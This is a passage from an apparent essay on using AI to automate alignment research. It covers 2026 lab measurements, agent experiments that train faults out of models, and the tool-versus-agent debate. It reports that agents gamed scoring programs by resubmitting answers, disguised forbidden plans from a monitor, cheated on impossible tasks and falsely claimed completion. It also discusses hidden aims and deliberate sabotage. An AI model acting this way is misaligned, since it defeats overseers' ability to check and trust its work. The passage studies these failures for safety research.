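Leike acknowledged this from the beginning. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, a critique on the EA Forum, quotes him as saying that an AI able to contribute much to alignment might arrive when AI was already automating machine-learning research in general. He thought this broader automation would probably happen anyway, in which case working on the alignment version wouldn't change the overall speed. The critic found the reply confusing. Leike's reply answers the charge that his team would cause the acceleration, but there would be just as little time if somebody else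 caused it.

Whether AI help makes a solution more likely to arrive in time depends on whether it speeds up alignment research more than capabilities research. Suppose that without AI help, people need ten years to solve alignment and six to build a system they can't control. If AI doubles the speed of both, they need five years to solve alignment and three to build the system, so the solution still comes too late.

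AI may not speed them up equally. A project's overall gain depends on the part that AI can't help with, a principle that engineers call *Amdahl's law*. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole project goes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. Anthropic has already run into this. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026), the company found that human review of code became the bottleneck once its model Claude was writing so much of it.

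Suppose, using invented shares, that half of alignment research is conceptual work that AI can't reliably speed up, compared with a tenth of capabilities research. If AI does everything else ten times as fast, alignment research goes 1.8 times as fast and capabilities research 5.3 times. Ten years of alignment work would then take five and a half years, and six years of capabilities work would take about fourteen months.

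In the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a commenter argued that capabilities research might be inherently easier to automate than alignment research. Developers can ultimately measure capabilities by things like revenue, and they can try again if something fails. Alignment depends on human judgment, which may be wrong, and some failures are permanent. If the commenter is right, no amount of effort on automating alignment research will remove this imbalance.

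Carlsmith sees some reasons for comfort. Models also cheat and flatter their users when they do capabilities research, so companies have a commercial reason to fix both problems. Alignment experiments also often need less computing power. But he agrees that mistakes do more harm in alignment. A company can restart a training run that cheating has spoiled, but it may not get a second attempt if cheating hides a flaw in the argument that a system is safe.

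### The 2026 measurements

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on how much of their research AI does. OpenAI judged that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Before June, its agents together worked fewer hours than its researchers. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay.

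But hours of work are an imperfect measure of progress. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had much more computing power than in 2025. OpenAI expected the overall pace of research to rise less than these figures.

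Anthropic rated AI's role in its work on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reported that Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

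During a sample week in July, most of the computing power for this research went to making AI more capable, and about 6% went to safety. The safety share was higher, at about 12%, for research that AI carried out. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) adds that Anthropic considered the safety figures conservative, because it counted work as capabilities work if it helped safety and capabilities equally.

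These are the companies' reports about themselves. In May, METR (2026), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies the abilities and risks of AI, had already reviewed what Anthropic wrote about automated research in its February risk report. METR concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its case. It found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic had also overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

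Around the same time, Benjamin Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) that AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

METR's next study points to a larger effect. It worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026), METR estimated from Anthropic's own index of benchmark results that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It widened this range to 1.3 to 3 to allow for other uncertainties. METR thought growth in computing power didn't explain the change and attributed about 80% of it to AI use in research, though it was very unsure of that share.

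In informal polls, some Anthropic employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. These guesses may be too high, but even the highest could be compatible with METR's estimate, because by Amdahl's law a twelvefold gain on half of the work would make the whole about 1.8 times as fast.

METR's estimate has weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. He also promised a report with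 Anthropic's own analysis.

The redactions illustrate a problem raised earlier by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Its report *When AI Builds AI* found the existing evidence insufficient for measuring or forecasting automated AI research, and noted that nearly all of that evidence depended on what companies chose to release. METR's study is better evidence than Todd had in the spring, and it makes a real acceleration more likely, but readers have to take much of it on trust.

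None of these figures measures how much alignment research has sped up. Anthropic's index of model improvement mostly concerns capabilities, and OpenAI counted all of its research together. The plan depends on alignment research speeding up at least as much as capabilities research, but OpenAI wrote that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".

### Making more time

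Carlsmith thinks a successful alignment MVP would reduce the need for a long pause, but he never offered automated alignment research as a replacement for slowing down. He thinks doing the research frantically while AI rapidly improves itself would still be extremely dangerous. By late 2026, several of the people in charge of building such systems also wanted more time.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government regulation and an industry-wide slowdown. Ghaffary reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI also urged a slower pace, but that he and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that companies would manage it themselves. President Trump called fears about AI's risks "a hoax" and rejected new rules. METR was midway through its study of Anthropic at the time.

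Competition helps explain how a company can ask for a slowdown while it accelerates. Anthropic had argued in June that a laboratory pausing alone would only change who was in the lead. It wanted several laboratories in different countries to be able to slow down together and verify that the others had done so. Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's co-founders, reported in his newsletter that about 1,337 people from the major Western laboratories had signed a statement with a similar aim. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of pacing automated AI development.

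OpenAI's data show one difficulty with doing this. On 7 August it restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, because of early evidence that Astra might have critical abilities in hacking. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%. But researchers used the chips for other work, and the amount for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall.

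The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has proposed a form of pacing that allows for this. Policymakers would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move its resources either to spreading the benefits of AI or to research that makes further automation safer. Under such a rule, the computing power moved from Astra in August could have gone to alignment experiments instead of training other models.

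## What AI systems have achieved in alignment research, and who can check it

AI agents can now carry out some alignment experiments from start to finish. They have done much better on problems where a program can score the answer than on questions where a researcher has to judge it.

### Training known faults out of a model

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 could find ways to train ten faults out of other models. The faults included deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy, here meaning giving in to a user's false belief. All ten already had public benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions.

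For each fault, they picked a small open model and set five agents to work on it in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each attempt went like this:

1. An agent read a survey of published methods and the other agents' results, chose a training method, and wrote a short paper describing it.
2. An automatic monitor read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's behaviour.
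3. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result where all five agents could see it.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

If a model stuck to the truth under pressure in 40% of cases before training and 70% afterwards, the method closed half of the gap to 100% and scored 0.5. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five benchmarks, which rewards methods that work on all of them. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43, so a method that scores 0.5 on all three does better. A method failed if it made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

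The agents made progress on all ten faults. On a benchmark the agents had never seen, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model every time. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods reduced bad behaviour in nearly all the tests with Petri, a tool that simulates difficult multi-turn conversations to provoke misbehaviour. When agents had only one benchmark to improve on, the gains did not carry over to others.

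Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten faults. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and submitted 30 in total, which Chen and colleagues implemented and scored. For each of the seven faults, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For three of the seven, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check on general abilities. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%.

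Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, for two reasons. First, the agents could see their scores and try again, while the researchers had one attempt. With even a few trials, a researcher might have noticed that an idea was damaging the model's arithmetic. Second, the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods, and the best of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. If 150 equally good methods were scored with a typical random error of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high. Luck of that size could explain a narrow win, but not a lead of 65 points on deception.

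In a further test, 30 new runs that each started from one of the human ideas did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. But the agents still drew on human research. Both groups read the same survey of the literature, and when Chen and colleagues removed the survey from one run on sycophancy, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29% to 21%. In the main experiment, 98% of the methods for sycophancy were variants of one approach, which built on earlier published work. The agents mostly adapted and combined methods that people had already invented, and tested them far faster than people could.

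The test that comes closest to the bootstrapping plan used a slightly weaker model to train a stronger one. Over about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The best set contained about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on a measure of good behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet was trying to raise the model's score on Petri, the tool that was the independent check in the main experiment. A model can improve on the situations Petri simulates without improving as much elsewhere.

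The same work appeared on Anthropic's blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's longer title is more accurate, because researchers already knew how to measure every fault in the study. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had reported a similar result on a smaller scale, with an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak with very little human help.

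### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), Anthropic announced an experiment on a problem closer to the old worry about superintelligence. People who supervise AIs smarter than themselves will sometimes correct them wrongly. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied a small version of this problem, in which a weak model labels the training data for a stronger one. They wanted the strong model to do as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

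Suppose the weak teacher picks the better of two chatbot replies 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% if trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the difference, which in this example would bring the strong model to about 65%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000, which would bring it to more than 79%.

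| | Learning from a weak teacher | Reducing deception |
|---|---|---|
| Human effort | Two people tuned four published methods for seven days | Researchers had up to eight hours per idea and one attempt |
| Best human result | 23% of the gap | 20% of the gap |
| AI effort | Nine agents worked for 800 hours in total | Five agents worked for up to 48 hours each |
| Best AI result | 97% of the gap | 85% of the gap |

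Wen and colleagues found that the agents' methods didn't always work in new settings. They tried two on new tasks. The best one helped with both mathematics and code, while the other helped with mathematics but failed on code. When they adapted one of the agents' best methods for Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, it gained half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspected that they had not gotten good enough judgments from the larger model, and thought asking for them differently might work better.

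Wen and colleagues found that the agents worked faster and got further when each started from a different, loosely described direction. Chen found that human ideas didn't help, but those ideas were much more specific. When Wen and colleagues gave agents specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, the results were also much worse. People may still be able to help by starting agents in different directions, even where they can't pick the best method.

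### Two papers that their judges rejected

Neither experiment required the agents to decide what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call *shadow evaluations*. They found two groups of researchers with unpublished papers, gave an agent each paper's central question, and had one of the original researchers grade the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the grader had already spent months on the question.

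One question was about the characters, or personas, that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables of data receives data unlike its training data. Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent six days, $3,000 of AI use and a computing budget. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the model that had done so well for Chen and colleagues.

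The graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They found the experiments poorly justified and the writing hard to follow. One grader wrote that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal could work.

Both graders thought the agents' literature reviews were good and their first hypotheses were similar to the graders' own. But the agents dropped those hypotheses after weak tests on small datasets, then wrote up the failures as if they were important negative findings. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. It finished with nearly two thirds of its budget for AI use unspent, and the other agent had 59% left.

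The agents did much better at engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve of their collaborators before the results were in. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The median respondent put the chance of a paper good enough for a weak acceptance at 30%.

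Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were grading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the cause probably wasn't a quirk of one model or of the software that ran it. Newer models may do better. But Opus 4.8 took part in both Chen's experiment and this one, so the tasks probably explain much of the difference between the results. In Chen's experiment, an agent could see from a score within the hour that an idea had failed, while an agent studying personas had to work out for itself whether a negative result meant the idea was wrong or the test was too weak.

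### Theory, design and test again

People who wanted to consult an oracle hoped it would provide a theory of friendliness, a finished design or a test of a design. Today's agents have made the most progress on design, if modest results such as a recipe for making a model less sycophantic count as design. People can run such a recipe without fully understanding why it works, as they could have run an oracle's code. But each recipe changes how an existing model behaves on measured faults. Nobody in these experiments asked an agent to design a system that would stay good for humanity as it became more powerful.

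AI also does a lot of testing. Chen and colleagues used it to provoke misbehaviour, grade some of the answers and read the agents' code. These tests find faults in existing models, which people can switch off and retrain. They are much less ambitious than asking what the world will be like in a hundred years if people launch a certain AI.

Researchers have hardly tried using AI systems for alignment theory. The study of personas comes closest, because its goal was to explain how models behave and not just to raise a score, but it failed. None of these experiments examined when a system that rewrites itself would keep its original goals. Wen and colleagues expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce methods that work but that people struggle to understand, at which point "science is no longer about understanding but merely hill-climbing". They suggest training agents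 to make their work easier to follow.

### Is good alignment research easier to recognise than to produce?

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky argued against relying on human review. He argued that an AI smarter than people will consider options they would never think of, and that its plans will depend on facts about the world that they don't know. A person in the thirteenth century could examine every part of an air conditioner's design and still not see why cold air would come out. In his view, if people can foresee everything a plan will do, the plan probably isn't powerful enough to save them.

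He also thought that people were bad at judging each other's alignment research. He wrote that the field had no "recognition function" for telling real progress from apparent progress, and that another billion dollars would mostly buy noise. In his view, researchers chose problems on which they could appear to succeed, and nothing corrected them. Engineers can learn from a bridge that collapses, but a failure to align a sufficiently powerful AI might leave nobody alive to learn from it.

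Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that in almost every kind of research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation". He expected AI systems to suggest ideas, find problems in them and propose repairs well before the systems became catastrophically dangerous. He didn't think any single plan would have to save the world, so people wouldn't have to evaluate one all at once. Even if they had to get the final step right the first time, they could learn a lot beforehand from experiments on weaker systems.

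The two men agreed on more than this suggests. Like Yudkowsky, Christiano thought that many alignment projects made no progress on the main difficulties, because people drift towards problems they can solve. He accepted that companies could build profitable AI without solving alignment, and that people would have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level questions. Yudkowsky thought that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they received a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that really work. So he too believed that people could follow a good solution much faster than they could find one, but he was imagining a textbook that everyone knew to be genuine, and people would not have that assurance about one written by an AI.

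John Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) considers what happens when the person asking for research doesn't understand the subject. It starts from a comic video in which a client orders seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another and some in green ink, and doesn't follow when the expert tries to explain that this is impossible. Wentworth expected people who ask an AI to solve alignment to be in the client's position. They might not know which questions to ask, or even which requests make sense.

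In Wentworth's main example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of a plan it has just suggested. A colleague inspects the model's internals and finds that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their boss is relieved that the model isn't trying to deceive them, and trusts the answer. Nobody notices that the answer has nothing to do with whether the plan is good. Wentworth expected real mistakes to be subtler, but he expected the client to fail without finding out in those cases too. A client who doesn't know about a failure can't correct it by trial and error.

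Better software might prevent some of these mistakes, but its designers have to know which ones to prevent. Wentworth therefore advised people who hope to hand alignment over to AI to become better at alignment themselves, especially at aligning systems much smarter than people. He didn't expect them to master this, but he thought even a partial understanding would help, because lack of understanding was the bottleneck.

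A later reviewer thought the post gave too little weight to Christiano's principle. If people couldn't recognise good ideas they hadn't thought of, someone who fully solved alignment would be no better at convincing others than someone with a wrong solution. The reviewer didn't believe this. People also depend on doctors, accountants and engineers every day without being able to do their work. But the reviewer agreed that a reckless company could ask its own AI about alignment and follow its reckless advice. The reviewer thought the approach could work only for people who moved one step at a time, reflected on each proposal for a long time and had strong protection against deception.

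Jan Leike's plan for OpenAI relied on Christiano's principle, and he lists it among his five reasons for hope in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth attributed most of his disagreement with Christiano to this principle, writing that his other views would mostly match Christiano's if he thought verification was generally easy.

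Part of the dispute comes from confusing "easier" with "easy". Suppose a theory takes a thousand expert-years to find and ten to check. Checking is a hundred times easier, as Christiano would expect, but a company with twenty qualified reviewers and a month to decide has less than two expert-years. Christiano could be right about the ratio, and the company could still approve a bad theory. The ratio also varies widely between kinds of alignment research.

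### Research that an experiment can score

As an example of the easier kind, suppose a team asks an agent for a training method that stops a model from giving in to users' false beliefs. In 1,000 test conversations where a user insists on something untrue, the model's answers stay correct in 400 before training and 700 after. The team can repeat the training three times, read the code, and try the method on another benchmark and another model. These checks take days at most, and the team can do them without having thought of the method. Wen and colleagues reported that they spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with them, which supports Christiano's view for this kind of work.

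An error can still get through, because the score measures only what the benchmark contains. If the user is wrong in all 1,000 conversations, a model that contradicts everybody will get a perfect score. A second benchmark with the same flaw will confirm the result, and tests of mathematics and general knowledge may not reveal the problem. This is a mild version of the difficulty with the friendliness test of 2010, which would have passed anything that met its criteria, friendly or not. Unlike that test, a sycophancy benchmark doesn't have to be right the first time. Ordinary users will notice as soon as they try the model that it argues with them when they are right, and the team can add such conversations and retrain it.

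Agents also find ways to raise a score without solving the problem. In Wen's experiment, they could submit answers to a scoring program as often as they liked. The agents picked the five yes-or-no questions they were least sure of, changed one answer at a time and resubmitted, learning the correct answers from whether the score went up. On mathematics problems, they noticed that the most frequent answer was often correct, and on coding problems they ran the code, so they didn't need the weak teacher for either.

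Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. But people caught the tricks because they could compare what the agents had done with what the task was supposed to require. The researchers recommended testing any method that agents discover on completely new datasets.

### Research that people have to judge

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes harder research tasks, which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment goes wrong in systematic ways. One such task is deciding what an experiment shows about a future AI. Wen's 97%, for example, is a result about two small models. Extending it to people supervising a superintelligence takes an argument that depends on whether people's mistakes resemble a small model's,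 and no benchmark measures that.

Another task is combining many results into an overall judgment that an AI is safe. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that one generation of AI researchers writes ten papers, each giving some evidence that the next generation has no hidden aims. To use invented figures, suppose the people in charge start by assuming a 50% chance of a hidden aim, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, ten of them reduce the odds to 1 to 1,024, or a chance of about 0.1%, which is low enough that most people would probably go ahead.

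Now suppose that all ten papers assume that a trained AI behaves like a character it learned from its training text, and that the character it shows in tests is the one it will keep. Someone who has read all the papers may still think there is a 20% chance that this assumption is wrong, in which case the papers reveal nothing and the chance of a hidden aim is still 50%. The overall chance is then

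0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 10%

which is about a hundred times higher than before. Ninety more papers based on the same assumption would leave it at about 10%.

In this example, every paper can be correct. Reviewers can repeat all ten experiments, get the same results, and find no mistake in the statistics. The error is treating the papers as ten independent pieces of evidence, and reviewers can find it only by identifying what the papers have in common and asking how likely it is to be true. Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, such as those that come from using the same technique. Others may be so familiar that nobody in the field writes them down.

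Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the ether, and gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues use this case to show that experts can be collectively wrong for decades and that experiments eventually correct them. In alignment, the decisive experiment would be to release the AI and see what it does, which may be too dangerous. Christiano would point out that people can still test the assumption on weaker systems. But they then have to decide whether the result will hold for a stronger one, which takes the same kind of judgment.

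### How often anyone notices a mistake

Human researchers make these mistakes too, so the plan would be no worse than ordinary science if people caught an AI's errors as often as their own. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect people to catch fewer of the AI's. AI makes some mistakes that people rarely make and so don't look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. Copies of one model are also likely to miss the same errors, and they can write more than anyone has time to read carefully.

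Their most interesting reason is that training an AI on reviewers' ratings can remove the mistakes reviewers catch and leave the ones they miss. Suppose an AI's papers contain 100 mistakes, of which reviewers would catch 90. Training removes 81 of those 90 but none of the other 10. The papers are now much better, with only 19 mistakes, but reviewers catch just 9 of the 19, where they used to catch nine out of ten. The same 10 mistakes get past them, in papers that look far more reliable. If the AI then writes ten times as many papers, 100 mistakes get through. Training could make matters even worse by teaching the AI to present weak arguments more convincingly.

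Many of the errors AI systems make at present are crude. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of a set of coding tasks that were impossible to do honestly, and GPT-5.5 claimed in 29% of samples to have finished an impossible task. The testers could easily recognise the cheating and false claims because they knew beforehand that the tasks were impossible. Someone reviewing a new argument about alignment does not know beforehand whether it is sound.

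Chen and colleagues looked for cheating in all 1,601 of their agents' attempts and confirmed it in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three for its fault, and none became a method that Chen and colleagues reported.

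The 2.4% figure includes only the cheating that was detected, so the true rate may be higher. The monitor that confirmed the cases was Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it may have missed whatever they missed. It could also read the agents' reasoning, where some of them openly described what they were doing. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent with a stronger drive for high scores might manipulate the evaluation itself. An AI that deliberately sabotaged research would be even harder to catch.

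Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating by their agents, which tended to abandon attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Their experiment also gives some evidence on whether AI can review open-ended research. Each agent could send drafts to three outside reviewing tools and to a copy of itself that saw only the finished paper. In about fifteen rounds, the copy never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that human graders later made. For example, a grader complained that the traits in the study of personas seemed hand-picked, and the copy had already called them "the friendliest possible case".

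The reviews didn't help much, because they listed the fatal problems among many minor ones and the agents treated them all alike. When a review criticized the basis of a study, the agent usually added caveats and narrowed its claims instead of starting again. One of the outside tools was much more lenient than the others and recommended acceptance for some early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight in their final reports.

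Even the encouraging result is hard to interpret, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this. They could have sent the original authors' papers to the same AI reviewers to check whether the reviewers rated good work any higher.

Human reviewers are not a very reliable standard either. In both 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Much of that disagreement is presumably about how interesting a paper is, not whether it is correct. But NeurIPS doesn't expect its reviewers to check every line, and deciding to trust a more powerful AI would require far more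 reliable reviewers than deciding to publish a paper.

Bowkis and colleagues propose measuring error detection directly. In one experiment, one team would have an AI hide errors in research papers, and another would search for them with AI assistance. In a second experiment, people from outside a field would use AI to help them judge its research, and experts in the field would then grade their judgments. Either experiment would give a detection rate, which a count of confirmed cheating can't provide. Such experiments need questions that somebody can already answer, so they suit finished research better than open problems in alignment. They could still show which review methods fail, which would give a company some reason to choose one method over another before relying on its AI's advice.

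## Question-answerers, agents and hidden aims

Any AI can make honest mistakes in alignment research, but an AI with a *hidden aim*, a goal it pursues while appearing to pursue the one its developers gave it, could also make mistakes on purpose and choose the ones reviewers were least likely to find. An AI with no goals, which only calculated and displayed results, could avoid this danger. Holden Karnofsky argued for such an AI in 2012, while explaining why GiveWell didn't recommend donating to the Singularity Institute.

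### Google Maps as a model

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, took Google Maps as his example. The program considers many routes, scores each by things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change a setting and look at another. Karnofsky called this kind of program a *tool* and contrasted it with an *agent*. Both work in two steps, and only the second step differs:

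1. The program calculates which action would do most to increase some quantity, using a fixed set of data.
2. A tool summarises the calculation for its user, including what the action would lead to and which other actions score well. An agent carries out the action.

Programmers who can separate the first step from the second can choose which second step to write. Karnofsky thought this separation was possible with nearly all existing software and suspected, with less confidence, that it would also be possible with a machine of general intelligence. He thought it was a mistake to describe a tool as wanting anything, and saw no reason to expect it to deceive its user.

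He also distinguished oracles from tools, which would not need to be boxed or to have good intentions. In the discussions he had seen, an oracle was either an unfriendly AI kept in a box or an AI carefully designed to want to answer helpfully. He thought the second kind would probably be as hard to build as a Friendly AI.

Karnofsky expected a tool with general intelligence to help so much with Friendly AI that it would make all earlier work on friendliness theory irrelevant. People could examine its reasoning without worrying that it was misleading them, and they could use it to test a goal before building it into an agent. He cared about testing because he thought complex plans usually fail without feedback, and launching an AI without it would stake everything on an untested theory. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if the Singularity Institute launched an AI that it believed it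 had proved Friendly, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. With a tool, a team that had twenty candidate goals could ask what an agent with each one would do in its first year, drop the alarming ones, revise the rest and ask again.

Karnofsky had made a related prediction in a conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype (GiveWell, 2011). He expected that in any field, including the study of intelligence itself, people working with computers would surpass unaided people before a computer could do so alone. He therefore thought new tools might well overtake the Singularity Institute's work before anyone had built a general AI.

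Karnofsky answered three objections. The first was that an AI would have to rewrite itself to become very intelligent, and that this would turn it into an agent. He replied that a tool could go through a set number of rewrites and stop, leaving people with a better tool. The second was that a tool would do something dangerous to get more data. He replied that his tool would take its data as given and, if more would help, display a proposal for collecting them. The third was that somebody would build an agent anyway to get ahead of others. Karnofsky doubted that anyone so reckless would slow down to apply a theory of friendliness, and thought the right response was security measures against such people.

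### Explaining a plan that nobody can follow

Yudkowsky replied the same year. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. No program can examine every possible plan, so a tool that solves very hard problems has to invent good ways of searching.
2. People often won't be able to follow the reasons for the plans it finds, so the tool has to choose an explanation as well as a plan.
3. To choose an explanation, the tool has to predict what readers will believe or do after reading it, and score the result.
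4. People then need a scoring rule that stays safe when a powerful program optimises for it, and finding one takes the same skills as building a Friendly AI.

He used the Rubik's cube to support the first premise. Anyone can count the moves in a solution, but it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. People did this by inventing new algorithms. To improve on humanity's best solutions, a tool would also have to do original research and write its own programs.

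The second premise already applied to chess. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion, could recommend a move, but its reason for the move was a tree of billions of continuations. Similarly, a tool might recommend a DNA sequence for a cancer-curing protein, and no person could confirm that the protein would fold as predicted.

Yudkowsky adopted a commenter's example of what might then go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease, and the tool scores its reports by how accurate they are. It reports that he will certainly die soon. He despairs and ends his life, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. If the tool instead scored its reports by how good the outcome was, a false report could score highest whenever it led the reader to do something the tool's rule counted as good.

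The third premise is the most questionable. Google Maps doesn't choose its display by predicting how the driver will react, because its designers settled the format in advance. Karnofsky's tool could also print its calculations in a fixed format, and then it would have no reason to pick words for their effect on people. But people couldn't follow those calculations, just as they can't follow Deep Blue's search tree. If the tool instead searched for a form that convinced them, it would be much closer to what people feared from an oracle.

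The two men continued in the comments, where Karnofsky tried to make his idea precise with AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical specification of an ideal general agent. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI only predicts its own future inputs, by combining an enormous number of programs. One program might represent the world as atoms and another as something no person would recognise, so users could ask AIXI only about its inputs. Karnofsky answered that Google Maps doesn't work the way his mind does either, yet its designers made it easy to understand. Yudkowsky rejected the comparison because Google Maps is far simpler than a mind. He said that even the winning entry in Netflix's contest to predict film ratings, which blended 107 algorithms, would be considerably harder to interpret than Google Maps.

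Yudkowsky conceded that a tool which never rewrote its own code would spare its builders the problems of self-modification, but he thought it unlikely that anyone could make such a tool smarter than people.

Karnofsky later moved towards Yudkowsky's view, as he explained in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had guessed that programmers could usually make an algorithm transparent, and that agents would be no easier to build than tools. The rise of deep learning and reinforcement learning made him doubt both guesses. He had also suspected that AI experts had a good argument against the Singularity Institute, probably the same as his own. But when Bostrom's *Superintelligence* drew their attention to the subject, he didn't see any of them make it. He still thought the tool approach had some potential.

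### Why people let tools act

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, granted that people could build tools and argued that they wouldn't stick to them. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, gave two arguments. The first is economic:

1. People want results. A driver wants to arrive, and directions are only a substitute for that.
2. If a person has to approve each action, the person's speed limits the whole process.
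3. As the AI improves, the person's approval adds less and eventually does harm.
4. Whoever removes the person will therefore outcompete whoever doesn't.

If human oversight accounts for half the time a trading program takes to decide, then by Amdahl's law, making the program faster can at most double the overall speed of its decisions. Chess illustrates the third premise. In contests where people could use computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and had the machine check for blunders. Later, players who weren't even grandmasters mostly chose among moves the machine suggested. From around 2007, human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

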